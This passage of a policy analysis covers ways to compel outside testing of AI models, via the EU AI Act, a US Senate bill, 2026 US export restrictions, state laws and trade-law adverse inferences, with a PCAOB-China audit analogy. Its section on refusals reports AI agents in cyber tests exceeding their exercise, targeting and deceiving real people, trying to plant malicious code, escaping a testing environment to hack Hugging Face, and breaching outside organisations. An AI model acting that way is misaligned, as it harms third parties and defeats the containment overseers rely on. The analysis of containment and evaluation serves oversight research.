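Five state-owned companies announced on 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, the oil refiner Sinopec, its subsidiary Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, China Life Insurance and the aluminium producer Chalco. China Eastern Airlines and China Southern Airlines followed in January 2023. By then the PCAOB had withdrawn its findings, so the airlines did not face an imminent ban. The companies mostly cited low trading volumes in New York and the cost of complying with American rules.

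All seven already had shares listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so they lost little by leaving. They also had unusually sensitive records. In the earlier condition for submitting to a test, pF + c < R, this means a small R and a large c, and the rule would be expected to drive out such companies. Their departure probably made the agreement easier for China to accept, because the PCAOB would not inspect audits of their future accounts. The PCAOB did inspect audits of some large state-owned companies in 2022, but the access it won afterwards covered a narrower group than the group China had been protecting.

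Share prices give a rough measure of what the threat cost everyone else. An event study compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that the wider market would predict. The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese shares traded in New York, fell about 10% on 10 March 2022, after the SEC named its first companies. It rose about 33% on 16 March, when the Chinese government promised to support the stock market and reported progress in the audit talks.

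An event study of those days can't easily isolate the effect of the threatened ban. Investors were also worried that China might face sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Shenzhen had just gone into lockdown. The government's promise on 16 March covered property and technology companies as well as audits. Still, such a large rise would be surprising if investors had mainly feared what inspectors would discover. They seem to have been more afraid of losing the market where they could sell their shares.

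This is also the main objection to the Act as investor protection. A ban would have hurt the Americans who already owned the shares, and a controlling shareholder could have used the low price to buy them out. The threat helped the American shareholders only because nobody had to carry it out.

### Did the law cause the access?

Williams said that access was "only possible" because of the leverage Congress had created. The PCAOB had earlier tried to get access without it. In July 2011 its chairman, James Doty, announced "accelerated efforts" to reach an agreement with China, according to Journal of Accountancy. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Sees Progress in China Inspection Talks* reported that after visiting Beijing the following year, he described his talks as "very substantive and productive". Nine years after Doty's announcement, the PCAOB still didn't have the access it wanted.

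The SEC had also tried a weaker penalty. In 2012 it charged the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms with refusing to hand over working papers. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. An SEC judge barred four of them from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but they appealed and in 2015 settled for $500,000 each. Some documents began to reach the SEC through Chinese regulators, but the PCAOB still couldn't carry out regular inspections.

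The timing in 2022 also supports Williams. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March, the same month the SEC began naming companies. Chinese regulators started forwarding documents in April, and the agreement followed in August. The threat was credible because the law required the SEC to act, and no foreign government could veto its decision the way China could have vetoed sanctions on North Korea. It also allowed enough time to negotiate.

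The threat worked partly because China was short of foreign capital, which would have made a ban more damaging. Its economy was weak in 2022, and a regulatory campaign against its technology companies had scared off foreign investors. The government might have made concessions on audits anyway to attract capital, but without the Act it could have kept both the listings and the secrecy, as it had for years.

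One case can't prove that full inspections were "only possible" because of the Act. Talks might have succeeded eventually, and the departure of some sensitive companies may have removed an obstacle. Still, the Act probably brought full inspections sooner than diplomacy would have. The evidence is less informative about governments that care little about foreign stock markets, or whose companies could easily raise money elsewhere.

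### Whether access still holds

Inspections have continued. In September 2025 Botic said that the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspecting Chinese and Hong Kong firms and had reported critical findings at each firm. The PCAOB has since published reports, dated December 2025, on BDO's Hong Kong firm and the mainland firm Da Hua. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) called it the first visit to the mainland by a head of the agency since the agreement took effect. The first inspections under the agreement took place in Hong Kong, so the inspections in Shanghai suggest that China has become more comfortable with them.

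American politicians are less satisfied with the agreement. In a July 2025 letter, Senator Rick Scott's office complained that it lets the Chinese government control access and withhold some kinds of information. This contradicts the SEC's published explanation of the agreement, which states that nobody may withhold or redact audit documents "for any reason". The PCAOB's experience in 2022 supports the SEC's account, but covers only eight audits. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether it really had "robust access by competent auditors", amid suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

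Companies may also have avoided using Chinese auditors. About 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States in 2025 by the time of Botic's speech, and firms outside China audited most of them. The PCAOB can inspect those firms without Beijing's permission, so their clients satisfy the Act. But an auditor with no office in China may struggle to check a warehouse or a bank balance there. Botic said the PCAOB would examine these audits closely.

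## What does AI law now do to a developer that refuses testing?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States automatically takes an AI model off the market because its developer refused an outside test. The EU can fine the developer for refusing and may also be able to restrict its model. A bill in the US Senate would bar a developer that refuses testing from releasing the model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline without any such law, although Anthropic said it had cooperated with testing.

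### From a request to a fine in the EU

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. Suppose model M, from the opening example, is on sale in the EU and the Office wants to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

The Office would probably start by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission ask for the documents that developers must keep about their models, along with any other information it needs to check that they are complying. Each request must set a deadline and state the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

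If the answer doesn't settle whether the developer is complying, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate M, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to matter across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, the Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. A compliance evaluation doesn't require evidence that M is dangerous, so a developer that withholds documents makes it easier for the Office to justify testing the model.

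The Act mentions access through an API, the interface that other software uses to communicate with a model, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. In force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it allows the Commission to demand:

- the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it
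- the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might adjust the model to answer them well.

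The regulation covers partial refusals too. Developers must make sure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can specify how quickly the model has to respond. A developer that admitted evaluators but made M respond very slowly would probably be in breach, much as a drug company can break FDA's rules by limiting an inspection. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so M's developer could object to handing over the weights if the Office could resolve its concern by querying M through an API. The developer can also ask for a later deadline if it gives good reasons.

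If the developer still refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules for these models, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which will seldom be hard when the developer has turned evaluators away in writing.

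*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the text of Article 101 contains no such tier. With a 1% maximum, a developer that knew its model broke the rules could cut its largest possible fine by two-thirds by keeping evaluators out. Equal maximums remove that advantage, as equal bans do in anti-doping law. The Commission must still set each fine according to the gravity and duration of the offence.

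Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, and it could exceed a small start-up's annual revenue. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually build up until the company complies, but it sets no rate for them.

Whether the fine is large enough to make a developer submit depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to fail and how much failing would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU provides 20% of a developer's turnover and that failing the evaluation would keep its model out of the EU for a year. In the earlier notation, F, the cost of failing, is 20% of turnover, and R, the cost of refusing, is 3%. Even if the evaluation is free, the developer submits only if it puts its chance of failing below 15%.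 If the Commission also kept untested models off the market for a year, R would rise to 23%. Then even a developer certain to fail would lose less by submitting, unless the evaluation cost it more than 3% of turnover. The fine alone is enough for developers that expect to pass, but the Commission needs a power to restrict models to get the others to submit.

### Can a refusal alone keep a model off the EU market?

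The Commission may request three kinds of measure under *Article 93* where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can ask developers to meet basic obligations such as keeping documentation. It can ask them to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even without an evaluation.

M's developer could therefore prevent a request for better safeguards by refusing the evaluation, but would remain exposed to a request to withdraw M. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, offers some support for this odd result. It connects safeguards with "identified systemic risks" and lists restriction and withdrawal among the ways to enforce a developer's obligations. One of those obligations is to give the Commission access on request.

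The developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that the preamble refers to the duties to document a model and control its risks, and that the Act already penalizes refusing access with a fine. They could add that a withdrawal isn't "necessary" until a fine has failed. EU courts also expect a measure to be proportionate, and withdrawing a model that millions of people use is a drastic response to a dispute about access. The Commission would have a better case if it restricted M only until the evaluators got access.

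The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find that the developer appears to have infringed the Act and that the matter is urgent "due to a risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal of access could establish the apparent infringement within a day, but the Commission would need other evidence of urgency, such as an incident, an alert from the scientific panel or worrying results from a similar model. In practice, this would work much like an adverse inference.

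A developer might also contest the interim power itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and a power to ban a product is arguably neither an arrangement nor a safeguard. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, and that an interim order only achieves the same result sooner. If a developer ignored a request to withdraw its model, the penalty under Article 101 would be another fine with the same maximum.

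The Act contains a presumption based on training compute, which a refusal to be tested doesn't trigger. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a model counts as having systemic risk. The developer can rebut this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The presumption gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but doesn't keep the model off the market.

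A developer that declines to produce evidence about its model's capabilities leaves the presumption of systemic risk in place. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk, but the criteria it must use, such as the model's size, abilities and reach, do not include refusing a test.

Timing may be the largest gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. In the opening example, an institute asked to test M in April, two months before its launch. If the AI Office had asked then, the developer could plausibly have refused without breaking the Act, and the Office might have had to wait until June to insist.

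### The first EU inquiries

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

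Two incidents that summer gave the Office its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said the Office's requests cover security, "external evaluation" and how developers monitor the use of their models.

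On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping human control. It later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, neither case involves an outright refusal. The cases are more likely to test how far the exemption for research goes. Some lawyers think it covers the incidents,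 because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

If a developer refused, the AI Office might struggle to act. Christoph describes its team for models with systemic risk as small and notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test such models. He cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A shortage of evaluators would also prolong any restriction on developers that refuse, as a shortage of inspectors could prolong restrictions on foreign drug factories. Uuk reports that Pour Demain has since joined other groups in an open letter urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines.

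The Commission already rewards cooperation in a milder way. It has told developers that it will place more trust in those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, while those who don't can expect more requests and have to supply more detail. Declining to sign isn't an offence. Meta was the best-known developer that hadn't signed when Christoph wrote in May.

### A Senate bill that bans the refuser

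The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) comes closer to a pure refusal rule than anything in the EU AI Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate commerce committee and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained using more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with those duties. The fine for breaching the duties or the deployment ban would be at least $1 million a day.

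Under the bill, the department would test the system, including by trying to get around its safeguards, and give the developer a report on the risks it found. It could recommend ways to contain them, but the bill gives it no power to block a system because of a bad result. A developer that refused to take part therefore couldn't lawfully release even a harmless system, while one that cooperated fully could release a system the department had just found to be dangerous, unless some other law prevented it.

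This looks backwards as a way to keep dangerous systems off the market, but the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including possible licensing rules, and it would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Refusals would leave the worst gap in its data, because the missing models may differ from the rest.

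Leaving out a pass mark also makes developers more willing to submit. Under the bill alone, F is zero, so the condition pF + c < R becomes c < R, and expecting terrible results gives a developer no extra reason to refuse. But a terrible report could lead officials to use other powers against the developer, so F is zero only if the rest of the government does not act on the report.

The fine alone may be too small to deter refusal. At the minimum rate, a year of refusal costs $365 million, which is 0.7% of a company's revenue if it takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The bill sets no upper limit, so its fine could be higher. But the bill doesn't give officials a separate power to take a system down, so its ban on deployment works only if companies obey it or the fines grow large enough to deter them.

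The duty to take part begins before release, because the bill covers anyone who takes steps to start training a system of that size for commercial use. A developer couldn't avoid the fine by keeping its system in-house, as it might under the AI Act. The bill doesn't define taking part, list acceptable reasons for refusing, or say whether a developer has to wait for the results before it launches. A developer that offered API access but withheld its weights would be in breach if the department considered the weights "necessary", and the bill provides no procedure of its own for disputing that judgement.

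### The American restrictions of 2026

While Congress left the bill in committee, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for testing for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Al Habtoor Research Centre notes. Just Security argues that the order couldn't have imposed licensing anyway, because that would have required a new law or an existing power that the order didn't invoke.

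Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, an existing power to restrict what foreigners may obtain, against two models Anthropic had just launched, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). The department forbade foreign nationals to use either model, even if they lived in the United States. Officials were worried about Mythos's skill at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably separate foreigners from its other users, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to the Cato Institute.

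On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers. OpenAI agreed to the limit but objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term default. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models returned to general use on 1 July. Fable came back with tighter safeguards that passed users to weaker models more often.

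The administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner writes that this leaves unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether developers that follow it may still share models with foreign governments.

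### Is this licensing?

Critics with quite different politics have called the American arrangement licensing in practice. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it a "licensing system in disguise", and Conner calls it "de facto" licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was really creating involuntary approval, and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

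Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission before it sells, knows what it has to show, and can appeal a refusal. The need for permission fits GPT-5.6 well, since the administration decided which customers could have it. It fits Anthropic's models less well, because they were already on sale when the government acted. That was more like a recall, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". In both cases, the companies did not know what they had to show and could not appeal. O'Brien quotes the complaint of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman: "No law. No process. No oversight." The critics are therefore right that the government controlled who could use the most advanced models that June, although the companies had fewer protections than licence applicants would.

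It is much less clear that the government punishes developers for refusing tests. A Cato Institute article concludes from the Fable case that companies "that do not submit to these pseudo-voluntary tests" will probably face retaliation. But it also reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that it was safe. If so, the restriction came after Anthropic had cooperated. OpenAI also cooperated and still had to limit its launch. Since neither company refused testing, the two cases can't show whether a developer that refused would have fared worse.

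They do show that submitting to tests didn't guarantee a launch, and this weakens the reason to submit. Let a be the chance that officials block a model after its developer accepts testing, b the chance that they block it after a refusal, and V what the developer loses if they do. The developer gains by accepting only if

(b − a)V > c.

Suppose V is $1 billion, testing costs $50 million and b is 30%. If officials block 20% of the models they test, accepting testing saves the developer an expected $100 million, twice the cost of testing. If they block 27%, it saves only $30 million, less than the cost of testing, so the developer should refuse. A government can therefore threaten refusers with severe penalties and still get little cooperation if it treats companies that cooperate almost as badly. The same problem arose with arms inspections in Iraq.

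Blocking some tested models can be reasonable, because a test that never leads to a restriction would be of little use, but the restriction should depend on what the test found. In Fable's case, the government relied on verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation, according to the Cato Institute. The claim that users could get around Fable's safeguards came from another private company. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose, O'Brien reports. Officials may have had classified information that Stamos lacked, but a developer deciding whether to accept the next test can't know that. It will see only that a company reported good results and lost its launch anyway.

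Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Transformer suspects that officials were less frightened by Fable than they claimed. But OpenAI, which was not in a comparable dispute, got a request before its launch, which suggests that the concern about hacking was at least partly real. Anthropic, however, got an order, and only after its launch. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models, the timing or the companies' standing in Washington.

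The James Madison Institute warns that once officials can use such discretion to block a laboratory's revenue, they can demand concessions, including ones unrelated to safety. A published refusal rule would reduce this danger, because a company would know which request it had to satisfy and could point out that it had done so.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

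The accord gives outsiders a regular role at all six companies, which the June order did not. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and must do so a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor appointed in December may have to negotiate its access without a common standard to cite. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. It might still worry about export controls, which the government has already used on a model after launch.

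### State laws and China's filing rules

Three American states regulate large AI developers by statute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the laws of California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| State | In force | Main duties | What it means for a developer that refuses outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
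| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | It may refuse, but must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation, are for breaking these duties |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 | It breaks the law if it doesn't have the audit |

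California's disclosure rule relies on unravelling to put pressure on developers that don't use outside evaluators. Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require independent audits. But an audit may involve less than a model evaluation, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most chatbots, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. During an inspection, the provider must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and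 give officials technical help.

Officials can warn a provider that breaks these rules and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, they can suspend the service. A provider that keeps inspectors out can therefore lose its market without any finding that its model is dangerous. The assessments largely cover political and other prohibited content, so a refusal may reveal more about a company's willingness to censor its model than about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer can keep an untested model for its own use.

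## When is there good reason to refuse, and what protects the refuser?

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped letting outsiders run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models because models under test had just acted against real people and organisations. This was a good reason, but a strict refusal rule could still have penalised the company. By the end of the month it was allowing the tests again under new conditions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers of safe models may also refuse because they fear theft, distrust the evaluator or cannot manage the delay. A fair rule has to allow for these reasons without giving every developer an excuse to refuse.

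### When the test does the harm

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their testing systems. They had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, they had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer refused it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and their investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The counts below come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

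| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, although most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI was partly at fault, because some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had set up live monitoring. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

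AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, after making the changes described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designs them. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

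Anthropic had another reason for caution. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three outside organisations through a testing partner's misconfigured environment, and that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic now asks outside cyber evaluators to keep models off the internet by default and to try to break their own containment before they start. It also asks them to tell the model what is off limits and to end any run that goes out of bounds.

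This objection is strong for tests of agents with their safeguards off, but weak for tests in which a model only answers questions. Refusing an outside test also doesn't remove the risk, because the developer will probably run similar tests itself. A developer's containment can fail too, as OpenAI's did when its agent hacked Hugging Face. And AISI's test did produce an important finding, because the institute had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way.

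The best remedy is a published containment standard that evaluators must meet before their request is binding. A developer could then postpone a test until the evaluators meet it, but could not refuse the test. Someone other than the developer should write the standard, because a developer could require precautions that no evaluator can afford. The developer also shouldn't be penalized when the evaluators aren't ready. AISI's pause lasted nearly two months, and a rule that kept a model off the market for that time would have punished its developer for the institute's mistakes.

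### Stolen weights and copied secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Every outside organisation that holds the weights is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Anthropic has been cutting the number of its own accounts with standing access to weights, and sending a copy to evaluators would partly reverse that reduction in access.

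Suppose, using invented figures, that theft would cost a developer $5 billion and that giving evaluators a copy raises the chance of theft by one in 200. The expected loss is $25 million, which is part of c, the developer's cost of being tested. If the evaluators instead work on the developer's own computers and the added chance falls to one in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the developer's serious objection becomes a slight one.

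Trade secrets are harder to contain, because evaluators can remember a training method after they leave. American law gives developers some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about secret pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that a company could be entitled to compensation if officials had promised to keep its data confidential and then used or disclosed it. A company that handed over data knowing that officials might use or disclose it had no such claim. A developer should therefore insist on a confidentiality promise in the law itself.

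Managed access answers most of the objection about secrecy. For its investigation of the incidents at the three organisations, METR got transcripts from outside the period in question and could talk to employees who had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic agreed to these terms for an initial eight weeks. Once an authority offers similar terms, a developer concerned about secrecy has reason to negotiate the conditions but not to refuse. A developer that still objects could be required to propose another way of answering the evaluators' question, as governments must under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

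### Doubts about the evaluator

Evaluators often depend on the companies they assess. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be lenient, which should worry the public more than the developer.

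A developer may worry that the evaluator will be unfair or incompetent. The evaluator might also advise a competitor or answer to officials who have a grudge against the company. An inexperienced team might mistake a harmless answer about viruses for a dangerous one. The swimmer Laura Azevedo refused her test out of similar distrust, and the rules of her sport gave her no way to ask for another laboratory.

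A choice among approved evaluators would have helped her, but a developer with a free choice might pick the most lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI authority could let the developer strike one or two names from its list of approved evaluators and then choose at random from the rest. The evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions, with only secrets and dangerous details redacted.

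### Cost and delay

Three weeks of testing is expensive if it delays the launch, though it costs little if the developer is still finishing the product. If model M, from the opening example, would earn $100 million a month, a three-week delay costs about $70 million in postponed or lost revenue. A small company may also have no staff free to answer the evaluators' questions.

Deadlines for the evaluators would limit this burden. If the evaluators started late or overran the agreed period, the developer could launch anyway. This would give the authority a reason to hire enough evaluators, but a dangerous model could reach the market if it hired too few. Allowing the authority one extension, with written reasons, would reduce that risk. Public money could pay for the testing of small companies' models, since these companies are the most likely to refuse because they can't afford the test.

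### "Facts available" in trade law

Trade officials have long dealt with companies that don't provide requested information. A country may impose an anti-dumping duty, an extra tariff, on goods that a foreign company sells there for less than their normal value, which is usually the price in the company's home market. This difference is called the dumping margin. To calculate it, the US Commerce Department needs the exporter's own records, which are usually abroad.

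Under the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, the Commerce Department must use "the facts otherwise available" if information is missing for any reason. It may choose facts that hurt the exporter only if the exporter failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability".

In an invented example, cooperating exporters have an average margin of 20%, and American competitors allege a margin of 60%. If Commerce always filled gaps with the average, an exporter with a true margin of 35% would gain by hiding its records. If Commerce always used 60%, that exporter would cooperate, but an exporter with a true margin of 12% would pay 60% if a fire destroyed its records. Under the American rule, Commerce could use 60% for the exporter that hid its records, but would have to fill the gap for the one that lost them without an adverse inference. The rule aims to ensure that nobody gets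 "a more favorable result by failing to cooperate", according to an explanation reproduced by the U.S. Court of International Trade.

The leading case on an exporter's best ability is Federal Circuit's *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States* (2003). Commerce had asked the Japanese steelmaker for a factor to convert one measure of weight into another. The company first said it couldn't provide the factor, then produced it after the deadline. Commerce drew an adverse inference, and the trade court sent the case back three times before the appeals court sided with Commerce. The appeals court held that an exporter must make the maximum effort it can. To draw an adverse inference, Commerce has to show that:

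- a reasonable exporter would have known that it had to keep the information
- this exporter either didn't keep it or didn't try hard enough to find it.

Commerce doesn't have to prove that the exporter meant to deceive it. The court allowed for honest mistakes, but not for carelessness or poor record-keeping.

Nippon Steel did better in a later dispute over sales data from its affiliates, which it said Japanese law limited its power to collect. In October 2024 the U.S. Court of International Trade sent Commerce's decision back in that dispute too, according to Trade Law Daily's *Commerce Failed to Show Exporter Didn't Act to Best of Ability* (2024). The court later recounted that Commerce hadn't addressed the argument about Japanese law or explained why the company's efforts over several reviews fell short of the most it could do. The court asked for better reasons without deciding that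 the company was right. A duty to give written reasons would protect an AI developer in the same way, because a judge could see whether officials had considered its excuse.

American law also requires Commerce to check any second-hand information it relies on, such as competitors' allegations, against independent sources as far as practicable. Under Annex II of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, authorities should use such information with "special circumspection", though a company that withholds information may get a worse result. In a 2012 dispute over Chinese duties on American electrical steel, a WTO panel applied a similar provision on subsidies and held that a failure to cooperate doesn't justify findings with no factual basis.

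American courts have said that the inference must not be punitive. In *F.lli De Cecco v. United States* (2000), a case about Italian pasta, the Federal Circuit held that the rate should be a reasonable estimate of the exporter's true margin, with some increase to deter others from withholding information. Congress weakened this limit in 2015. Commerce may now apply the highest rate available, and it needn't estimate what the margin would have been if the exporter had cooperated. It can also reuse a rate from another stage of the same proceeding without corroborating it. If it chooses the highest rate, it must still base that choice on its evaluation of what led to the inference.

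In an AI case, the "facts available" would be results from comparable models. If M's developer refused white-box access without a good excuse, the authority could assume that M was as dangerous as the worst comparable model anyone had tested. It would look for corroboration in user reports and in tests through the ordinary interface, then restrict M as it had restricted the other model. If the developer had cooperated but lost some of its records, the authority would assume that M was typical. This approach is fairer than declaring every untested model "unsafe", because the restriction depends on evidence about real models. But it works poorly at the frontier, where the newest model may have no comparable model and results from its predecessor would understate what it can do.

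### Lessons from the breathalyser

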